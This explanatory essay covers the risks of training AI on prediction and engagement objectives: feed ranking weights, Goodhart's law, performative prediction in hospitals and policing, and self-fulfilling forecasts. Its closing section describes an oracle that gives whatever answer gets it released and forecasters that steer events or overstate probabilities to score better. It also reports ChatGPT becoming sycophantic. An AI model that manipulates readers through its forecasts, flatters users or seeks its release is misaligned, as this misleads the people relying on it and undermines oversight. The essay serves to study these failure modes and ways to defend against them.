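# Risks of training AI systems to predict and to maximise engagement

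## What does it mean to train a system to predict, or to hold attention?

Most AI systems today get their behaviour from training. A computer repeatedly runs a model on examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, often billions of them) to raise or lower a measured quantity, called the objective. Two objectives behind much of the AI that people use daily are prediction and engagement. A language model, the kind of system that runs ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next piece of a text, and a medical model may learn to predict whether a patient will survive. Engagement means measured use, such as clicks, replies, time spent or return visits. Social media companies use it to order their feeds, and chatbot companies look at related numbers when they decide which version of a model to release.

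Either objective can lead to harm. People act on predictions, so a forecast can change what happens to the person it is about. Some researchers also worry about what a very capable predictor might do. A system that is good at holding attention may do so by showing users things they regret having seen.

### Learning to predict

Training a predictor means lowering its loss, a number that measures how wrong each prediction was. For a language model, the computer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss depends only on p, the probability the model gave to the actual next token. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) gives the loss on one token as −log₂ p, in bits. The loss is 1 bit if p is 1/2, 2 bits if p is 1/4, and about 10 bits if p is 1/1,000. The loss on a long text is the average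 over its tokens, which engineers call cross-entropy. Some report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits. An average loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. The unit comes from data compression. A program that uses the model's probabilities can store the text in about as many bits as the model's total loss on it, so better predictions let the program store the text in fewer bits.

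Because the loss is logarithmic, a model does best by matching the frequencies in its data. Suppose that after some phrase the next word is "tea" three times in four and "coffee" otherwise. A model that assigns them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 has an average loss of 0.81 bits. Assigning 1/2 to each raises the average to 1 bit, and assigning 99% to tea and 1% to coffee raises it to 1.67, because the loss is then so large whenever the word is coffee. The frequencies are those of what people wrote, so where most writers repeat a mistake, predicting the mistake lowers the loss.

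Pretraining applies this procedure at enormous scale. Engineers start with random parameters, feed in text, compute the loss, work backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to it, and adjust them all slightly to make the text more probable. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's account of its own work, describes modern AI as resting on a predictor trained on a very large body of data, with most other techniques only harnessing what this training produces. Progress on this objective has recently sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which the company scored on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after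 that, about seven times faster.

A pretrained model continues text, which doesn't always help the user. It may well follow a question with more questions, because its training text includes lists of questions. Post-training is the later stages of training that shape how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains ChatGPT. Engineers first fine-tune the pretrained model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models, then run reinforcement learning. During fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict text, but someone has chosen that text as an example of a good answer.

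Reinforcement learning makes actions that earned a higher reward more likely. The model receives a prompt and writes several responses, a scoring system rates them, and an update shifts the model towards the higher-rated ones. In pretraining, the right answer is fixed text that the model's output cannot change, whereas in reinforcement learning the score depends on what the model writes. Any habit that raises the score therefore gets stronger, including habits nobody intended. OpenAI combines several signals into the reward, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it, and the relative weights of these signals shape the result. In April 2025 the company added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it believes helped to make the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree.

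Companies also select among finished models. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of users, and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If companies tend to release the version that people use more, they select for engagement even when no reward signal measures it.

### How a feed ranks posts

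Engagement-based ranking means ordering items by how likely a user is to react to them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, give Twitter as an example: in April 2023 its algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as a reply, a retweet or a stay of at least two minutes. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains the arithmetic in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* A model estimates the probability of each reaction, the ranking program multiplies each probability by a weight, and the sum is the post's score:

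score = Σ (weight of reaction × predicted probability of reaction)

In a hypothetical feed, likes have weight 1 and replies have weight 15. For one user, the model predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply for post A, and a 4% chance of each for post B.

| | Like (weight 1) | Reply (weight 15) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.01 × 15 = 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Post B | 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 | 0.04 × 15 = 0.60 | 0.64 |

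Post B ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it as to like Post A. If replies counted the same as likes, Post A would rank first, by 0.11 to 0.08. Post B moves ahead once a reply weighs more than twice as much as a like. The predictions are identical in both cases, so the ranking here depends on a weight that someone at the company set by hand.

Twitter, now called X, still works this way. X (2026) lists 15 predicted actions in the public description of its "For You" feed. Predicted likes, replies, reposts and shares raise a post's score, while a predicted block, mute or report lowers it. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the company released far more of its code in August 2026, including the weights. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's reading of that release, a like had a weight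 of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. Those weights give post A above a score of 0.10 and post B 0.22. But a predicted one-in-a-thousand chance that the user reports post B would subtract 0.234, bringing its score below zero.

These weights multiply predicted probabilities, so a weight of −234 for a report does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes a post has already received. Reports are rare, and a rare reaction needs a large weight to affect the score. The weights also change over time. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, a ratio of 27 to 1. In August 2026 the ratio was 10 to 1. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code by a user called Mick, puts the weight for "not interested" at −43.2 in August 2026 and −55.72 by December.

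### From forecasting to steering

The part of a feed that learns is a predictor, much like a language model. X's ranking model uses a design ported from the language model Grok-1. It takes in what a user has liked, replied to and shared, and outputs probabilities, such as a 4% chance that the user will reply to a post. These probabilities are forecasts and have no effect by themselves.

But when a feed sorts posts by these forecasts, the forecasts can change what users do. The feed puts a post at the top because it predicts a reply, and the user replies to something they might otherwise never have seen. The model then uses that reply in making its next predictions. Narayanan calls this a feedback loop between users and the algorithm, and it is why a feed's effects are hard to work out from its published code. In 2023 paying subscribers had their scores multiplied by two to four, but their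 reach could have grown by less or more than that, depending on how people reacted as the posts spread. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for forecasts like these, which change the outcome they predict.

The two objectives are more closely related than they look. Unlike a weather service, which cannot change the rain it predicts, a feed controls much of what people react to, so accurate predictions of their reactions can be used to influence them. A chatbot goes through a similar change during training. It first learns to predict what comes next in a text, and reinforcement learning then trains it to choose words that will score well.

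### Proxies and preferences

Designers use replies, clicks and minutes spent as proxies for something they want but cannot measure directly, such as value to the user. OpenAI likewise treats its in-house tests as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users".

The case for engagement as a proxy rests on revealed preference, the idea that behaviour shows what people want. Somebody who watches cooking videos every night presumably likes them, even if they say otherwise in a survey. But stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked, can differ from revealed ones, and on social media they often seem to. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished the content that draws engagement from the content that an ideal feed would put first. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*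 (2025) let users choose the values their feeds should favour, and the resulting order had no correlation with the engagement-based one.

Neither what people say they want nor what they do reliably shows what is good for them. People give flattering answers to surveys, and they can sincerely ask for a feed that they would find dull. Some of their behaviour is reflexive. Milli and colleagues also point out that users choose whom to follow, so an angry feed may partly reflect deliberate choices. To address this, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the ten that the algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They then asked users, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

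Even a good proxy can go bad once someone optimises it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. Replies show how this happens. People reply to posts that interest them and to posts that infuriate them, and as long as nobody ranks by replies, a high count is a fair sign of interest. Rank by predicted replies, and the top of the feed collects whatever draws replies for any reason, quarrels included. X seems to have run into exactly this. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that hold attention by provoking anger), as 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports. By Bier's account, the company gave predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost" and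 ragebait fell roughly tenfold. (The published code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large.)

Writers adapt too, and some will write posts just to get replies once they know that replies increase reach. X has built labels for such posts. Mick quotes X's description of a label's effect, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post", but could not confirm that the rule is in force. Goodhart's law is a tendency, and companies can fix a proxy when it fails, but they first have to notice the failure, which engagement figures alone will not reveal.

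### Three claims that need separate evidence

Critics of these systems often run together three claims that can be true or false independently.

The mildest claim is that the objective omits something that matters, which can be true even if the system changes nobody's mind. A feed designed to count replies, but not whether readers were glad to have seen the post, has this fault. Researchers can show that the omission has consequences by comparing what the system selects with what people say they value, as Milli and colleagues did.

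A stronger claim is that the system's output changes the opinions, moods, habits or tastes of the people it measures. Establishing this requires an experiment that gives randomly chosen people a different feed or chatbot and measures them afterwards, preferably some weeks later, because comparing feeds can't show whether people changed. In the survey by Milli and colleagues, participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading the tweets that the algorithm had picked, but they reported this right after reading, and the feeling may have faded within hours.

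The strongest claim is that the system learns to cause such changes in its readers because they are rewarded. A feed might instead make its readers angrier only as a side effect. To show that it has learned to make them angrier, one has to show that training or selection rewarded the change in readers, and that the system would behave differently without that reward. Such learning looks unlikely within a single ranking decision on X, because X's published ranking formula adds up reactions to the post at hand and has no term for what the reader will be like next month. But platforms also run A/B tests to find the ranking algorithms that bring users back, and a version that made people more dependent on the app could win such a test without anyone intending it.

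Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 American users of X about their values and examined their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them, as Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports. This is good evidence that the algorithm's objective omits something. The paper also refers to "runaway feedback loops of increasing value misalignment", but the study was observational, as Epstein told 404 Media. Suppose a user has always argued with political opponents and always will. As the model gets better at predicting those arguments, it supplies more occasions for them, so the feed grows steadily worse by the user's own standards even though the user hasn't changed. The findings fit that explanation at least as well as one in which X is making its users angrier. Telling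 the two apart would require measuring the same people over time.

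## When does an accurate prediction do harm?

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only an accurate forecast, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. But the predictions that hospitals, banks and police forces use are usually performative, meaning that acting on them changes what happens to a person or a neighbourhood. Acting on such a prediction can be wrong even when the prediction is accurate, and sometimes the resulting harm makes the prediction look more accurate.

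### Treating the wrong patients

The clearest example is hypothetical and comes from *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025). A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, to ease their illness rather than cure it. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the hospital to use it less. The hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, reasoning that the side effects are worth bearing for them. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts, from how fast a tumour is growing, whether a patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance of survival and they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy, so the patients who would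 benefit no longer get it, while those who don't benefit still do.

To see what happens to the model's score, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Those with slow-growing tumours have a 60% chance of survival with or without treatment. Those with fast-growing tumours have a 40% chance with treatment and 20% without.

| Who receives radiotherapy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survivors out of 200 | AUC |
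|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the old policy) | 60% | 40% | 100 | 0.60 |
| Patients with predicted survival above 50% | 60% | 20% | 80 | 0.71 |
| Patients with fast-growing tumours | 60% | 40% | 100 | 0.60 |

The last column shows the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the usual measure of how well a medical model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, for a model that makes only two predictions, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher prediction and the share of patients who died who had the lower one. Under the old policy both shares are 60%, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy the shares are 60 of the 80 survivors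 and 80 of the 120 patients who died, so the AUC rises to 0.71 even though 20 more patients die.

The policy in the bottom row would have halved the use of radiotherapy without causing any more deaths. The hospital could not have discovered this from its own records, because every patient in them had received the treatment.

### What the theorem covers

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful to a group of patients if the group's expected outcome is worse under the policy based on the model than under the old policy. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once the hospital uses it. This differs a little from the everyday meaning, in which the prediction itself comes true. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them survived. It still counts as self-fulfilling because AUC measures only how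 well a model ranks patients, and its ranking was correct.

The main theorem assumes that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, that the new policy treats only some patients, and that the mix of patients stays the same. It also assumes a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. Under these conditions, some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. If the hospital treats the patients with the best predicted survival, and the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of surviving, the model will be self-fulfilling. It is harmful if the new policy withdraws treatment from a group that was benefiting from it. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on past records, so a high validation score does not rule out harm.

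Conversely, a policy that helps patients can make a model look less accurate. Suppose that without a preventive drug, 40% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients have heart attacks, and that the drug halves the risk. If a hospital gives the drug only to the high-risk group, that group's rate falls to 20%. With groups of equal size, the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and an administrator who watches only the AUC might withdraw a policy that is preventing heart attacks.

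Another common check is calibration, which tests whether 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of an outcome go on to have it. The radiotherapy model would fail this check, because its 40% became 20%, and the heart attack model would fail it too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated in use only if, for each group, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This is slightly too strong, because a model can be useful without changing the outcome it predicts. If a hospital stopped treating slow-growing tumours, survival would stay at 60% and 40% and the model would remain calibrated, but 100 patients would avoid the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

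This shows that accurate predictions can do harm, but gives little evidence of how often they do. The paper uses no patient data, and real doctors seldom treat everyone alike. However, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared in its simulations with moderate treatment effects, which suggests that the problem does not require unusual conditions. In some cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. The example also reflects real practice in small-cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, because they expect aggressive treatment to be futile. Whether this causes deaths depends on how well the treatment would have worked for those patients, which a prognostic score does not measure.

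### Why retraining does not solve the problem

When a model's predictions drift away from the facts, the usual response is to retrain it on newer data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out where this leads. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. With performative predictions, the data depend on the model. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using that model, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a case z. The performative risk is then

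PR(θ) = E<sub>z∼D(θ)</sub> [ℓ(z; θ)]

or in words, the model's average loss on the data that its own use brings about. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the world they describe.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if its use produces data on which no other model would have a lower loss, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

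Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% makes heads come up 74% of the time. If the forecaster moves to 74%, the chance becomes 74.8%, and repeated retraining settles at 75%, where the forecast is stable and exactly right. Yet a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though heads then comes up only 77% of the time. Overstating the chance makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the squared error by more than the overstatement raises it. The incentive to overstate grows with the forecaster's influence on the coin.

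Stability and optimality are both defined by the forecaster's loss, and neither accounts for what happens to anyone else. In the radiotherapy example, a retrained model predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, which is now correct. The hospital keeps withholding treatment, so further retraining changes nothing and the harmful model is stable. It is also optimal, because its average squared error is 0.20, while any model that led the hospital to treat fast-growing tumours would have an error of at least 0.24. The error would be higher because treatment would lower the death rate in that group from 80% to 60%, making outcomes harder to predict.

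Retraining may never settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. If any one of these conditions is missing, it can fail to converge. Even when it does converge, the stable model can be far from optimal, according to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021).

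*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes how acting successfully on a prediction can also make later predictions less accurate. A hospital predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and gives them extra follow-up care, which keeps them at home. A model retrained on these results learns that such patients are low-risk, so it underestimates the danger for later patients, who may not get the follow-up. The review also covers many methods for finding an optimal model directly. Their main difficulty is that nobody knows D(θ), the way the world will respond to a model, before that model is used.

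### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Acting on a prediction changes the outcome in medicine, but in policing it can also change which outcomes are recorded. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor of crime-prediction software, on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest of the city, although estimates based on a public health survey put drug use at similar rates everywhere. The algorithm picked out the areas that already had the most recorded drug crime. If the police had followed it, they would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

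Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers sent to a location would record 20% more crime there, and fed the extra records back into the algorithm day by day. The gap in predicted crime between targeted places and others kept widening. In their words, the software was "predicting future policing, not future crime". This was a simulation and, as The Markup (2021) points out, did not use predictions that PredPol had made for a police force. Critics have also questioned the drug-use estimates. HRDAG, where Lum worked, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback result holds whether or not those estimates are right. That is correct, but the result does depend on the assumption that more patrols lead to more recorded crime.

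*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for a neighbourhood, and its share of the balls is that neighbourhood's share of recorded crime. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood, put the ball back, and add another of the same colour if they find a crime. They record crime only where they patrol. If two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the shares drift to a random split that depends on the starting records, and the police never learn that the rates are equal. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, all patrols eventually go to the second. Both results occur even if the officers are unprejudiced and record exactly what they find.

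Residents' reports weaken the loop, because residents report crimes regardless of where the police patrol. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports do not remove the loop, but their formula suggests that the remaining distortion can be small. With the same rates of 10% and 11%, and equal weight given to crimes that patrols discover and crimes that residents report, the first neighbourhood ends up with 46% of the patrols and has 48% of the crime. A runaway loop needs records that come mostly from patrols, which is more plausible for drug possession than for burglary.

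The researchers also propose a fix. If the police spend 90% of their time in one neighbourhood, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there. In simulations, this brought PredPol's predictions back to around the true ratio, although they remained noisy. The fix works only if the records otherwise track real crime, which the researchers doubt. For hospitals, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* similarly suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced.

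The best field evidence is more reassuring than the simulations. Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map of 20 small target areas. An algorithm had drawn some of the maps and human analysts the others, and chance decided which kind the officers got. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but no more in proportion to the crime there. (Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop PredPol's method.)

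This is good evidence about that system, which predicted burglary and car crime, mostly from victims' reports, but it doesn't test the drug-arrest loop. The design was also not suited to finding a feedback loop that builds slowly, because the algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same neighbourhoods and any distortion in the records could affect both. Brantingham and colleagues add that the arrests may have been biased under both kinds of map.

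### The case against predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that such problems are typical of predictive optimisation, which it defines as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about them based on the prediction. PredPol falls outside this definition because it predicts places. Wang and colleagues collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight with serious consequences. These included COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and systems for hiring, lending and investigating families for child abuse.

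Their first objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college that correctly predicts a student will drop out might offer tutoring, even though the student is leaving because of a move to another city. If a court sets higher bail because a model predicts reoffending, the higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely.

Other objections concern the predictions themselves. Developers predict proxies, such as arrests instead of crimes, or the cost of a patient's care instead of the need for it. They train a model on one population and sell it for use on another. Social outcomes are also hard to predict. A model with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that had 137. Epic, a large American health software company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, but outside researchers measured 0.63. The remaining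 objections are that error rates differ between groups, that people cannot effectively contest a decision, and that people learn to game the model.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show why theirs is an exception. But the evidence is stronger for some systems than others. For the life insurance model, the evidence for all seven objections is partial or circumstantial, sometimes because the company has disclosed so little. The eight systems were also chosen for their high stakes, not at random. The findings seem enough to justify demanding evidence from a developer before deployment, but not to show that most such systems do more harm than good.

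Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues answer, used the umbrella example to argue that in many policy problems the right action is obvious once you have the prediction. Wang and colleagues report that they have never encountered a real case where they didn't need to work out the effect of the action. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) gives them some theoretical support. It proves, for a simple class of yes-or-no models, that the best measurement for predicting an outcome is almost never the best one for improving it. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) analysed a field experiment that nudged students to renew their financial aid. It concluded that prediction without an experiment "could have led to a bad policy", while combining prediction with estimates of whom the nudges helped could bring sizeable gains.

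### Are people any better?

Defenders of these models can fairly reply that somebody still has to decide without one, and that a judge setting bail or a doctor rationing ventilators is also making a prediction. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that people often decide without spelling out their goals. Doctors also make self-fulfilling predictions without software. If they withdraw treatment because they think it futile, the patient usually dies, and the judgement looks correct. In Los Angeles, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', although the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm was better. A flaw in a model is therefore a reason to drop it only if the alternative has neither the same flaw nor a worse one.

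Whether the model is better than human judgment has to be settled case by case. COMPAS, for example, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Human inconsistency also has one advantage. When doctors disagree about a prognosis, some treat patients whom others would have given up on, and the results show who was right. A fixed cutoff removes this chance to learn. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the technology improved enough to save some of them, nobody would find out, because none of them would receive it.

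### What a randomised trial would show

Randomising a model's use is the direct way to find out whether it helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen doctors or clinics have access to the model, others do not, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, 40% of patients would survive in the clinics with the model and 50% in the clinics without it. The trial also compares using the model with relying on human judgement alone, because doctors in the comparison group decide as they normally would. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model gives weaker evidence, since other things change at the same time. Yet, as van Amsterdam and colleagues read them, the monitoring plans of the American and European medicines regulators seem to focus on predictive performance.

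Trials can be slow, since a lender may wait years to learn who defaults. An average result can hide harm to a small group. The result also applies only to the model and cutoff tested, so it may no longer hold once the model is retrained.

Ordinary records rarely show whether a prediction affected the outcome. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) explain in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that a model usually gives the same prediction to everyone with the same characteristics, so nobody can tell whether the prediction or the characteristics led to the outcome. They identify conditions under which the two effects can be separated. One is some randomness in the predictions, so that similar people receive different ones. Another is a model that outputs a few categories instead of a continuous score, because people just above and just below a boundary are nearly alike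 but receive different predictions. In either case, the institution must have recorded both its predictions and the outcomes.

Fybish and Susnjak note that deliberate randomness raises an ethical problem when it means withholding a treatment that the model recommends. They propose sorting applications by how strongly predictions affect outcomes and how serious the consequences are, and reserving the most demanding safeguards for those that rank high on both. This is a sensible way to allocate trials and oversight, but it requires an estimate of how strongly predictions affect outcomes, which accuracy figures do not provide.

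## Could a powerful system that only predicts be dangerous?

Every harm in the previous section needed somebody to act on a forecast, such as a doctor withholding treatment or a police force sending a patrol. That makes prediction look like one of the safer uses of a powerful AI. Safety researchers call a system that answers questions and does nothing else an oracle. If someone asks an oracle about next year's wheat harvest, it only outputs a number, and its objective rewards accuracy whether the harvest is good or bad. Such a system seems to have no goals in the world, and so no reason to deceive its users or resist shutdown.

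A system that only predicts still affects the world through its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) deliberately assumed a worst case in which an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and release earns the highest reward. The oracle therefore gives that answer, however well its designers have isolated it. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption about reward. Later work raised a similar concern without that assumption, starting only from an objective of making accurate forecasts.

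### How accuracy can favour a bank run

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a forecasting system designed to be accurate that ends up interfering with the world. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues worked out the mathematics behind such stories in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects the best score from stating the probability it actually believes. Squared error and the loss used to train language models are both proper, which is why the best forecast in the tea and coffee example was the true frequency. But this guarantee depends on the assumption that the forecast cannot affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption.

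Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the chance that a bank will fail. If the forecast is 40%, some depositors who read it withdraw their money, and the chance of failure is 40%. If the forecast is 95%, most of them withdraw, and the chance becomes 95%. Each forecast is correct once people have read it. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a forecast a fixed point. When a forecast p is correct, its expected squared error is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

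| Published forecast of failure | Chance of failure afterwards | Expected squared error | Expected log loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.29 |

If the only choices are 40% and 95%, the panic at 95% scores better because its squared error is about a fifth as large. The objective rewards certainty, whether or not the bank survives. As the top row shows, a reassuring forecast of 5% would score as well as 95% if it too made itself true. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the post from which the 2023 paper grew, proves that the more confident of two self-fulfilling forecasts always gets the better score under any proper scoring rule that treats the two outcomes alike. Rules that treat the outcomes differently can favour one of them outright.

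The best-scoring forecast may not even be honest. In the bank example that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the chance of a run after a forecast p is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct once published. The 10% and 90% forecasts each have an expected squared error of 0.09. A forecast of 100% has a lower expected error, 0.054, although the true chance of a run is then only 94.6%. As with the biased coin in the previous section, the forecaster gains more by making the event more predictable than it loses by overstating its probability. The post compares this to a trader who owns securities that pay out if a candidate wins. Once the trader holds enough of them, it can be worth buying more at a loss if the purchase improves the candidate's chances.

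Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. If each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the actual chance by a quarter of a point, the forecast that scores best under log loss can be off by up to 5 percentage points, according to the post.

A different scoring rule can reduce the problem but not remove it. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the best forecast as close to honest as one likes, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. Such rules have to penalise mistakes at some probabilities exponentially more than at others, so a system trained with one might forecast well near two-thirds and badly near one-half. No rule can do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative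 Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model that also includes audits. Even without that incentive, an honest forecast may still be the one that ruins the bank.

### What ordinary training rewards

These results describe which forecasts would score best, but a real system will not necessarily find them. For a system to act on the incentive, its forecasts must reach people who respond to them, and it must be able to predict the response. A third, more doubtful condition is that its choice of forecast depends on the score it would get after people have responded.

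Pretraining text is fixed, so the model's forecasts cannot change the outcomes reported in it. A bank that failed in an archived news story failed whatever probability the model assigned to the failure. Training on past data therefore does not directly reward the model for steering events toward outcomes that are easier to predict.

More surprisingly, the same can be true when the forecasts are live. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast, waits for the outcome, and adjusts the model using the pretraining method. The adjustment moves the forecast towards the outcome and ignores the possibility that a different forecast would have led to a different outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, in suitable conditions, this leads to an honest forecast rather than the one with the best score, as repeated retraining does in the coin example. But the result can still be bad. With their formula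 for the bank, a forecaster that starts at 55% and keeps moving to the observed chance drifts down to 10%, while one that starts at 65% drifts up to 90%. Nothing in the training favours the panic, which results from the forecaster's starting point.

Other training methods do reward steering. Reinforcement learning strengthens forecasts that scored well, including those that scored well because they caused a panic. Choosing among finished models can have the same effect. If a company ran twenty versions of a forecaster on twenty separate groups of banks and kept the one with the best record, a version that set off bank runs could win, even if every version had learned only from past data.

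It is also uncertain how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) observe in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that past data contain no case in which a model would have gained or lost by considering its own influence. The data do contain people reasoning about how forecasts change events, and a capable model could apply that reasoning to itself. At the extreme, Hubinger and colleagues warn that highly predictable worlds are not generally good ones, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Bringing about such a world would take far more influence than a forecast about one bank provides, although influence could add up over many forecasts. The case that a model trained only on past data would be dangerous relies on a guess about how it will generalise, while the case for one trained on live feedback relies on a mechanism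 that engineers already use. The training method therefore seems to matter more here than whether a system is called an "oracle".

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a design called a counterfactual oracle to remove the incentive to manipulate people altogether. Each answer the oracle gives has a small, random chance of being hidden. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and then people read its answer. Manipulating readers can't increase the oracle's reward, because it is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. Its best policy is therefore to predict what will happen if nobody sees the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a diagram of causes and effects, which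 has no path from what people do after reading the answer to the reward.

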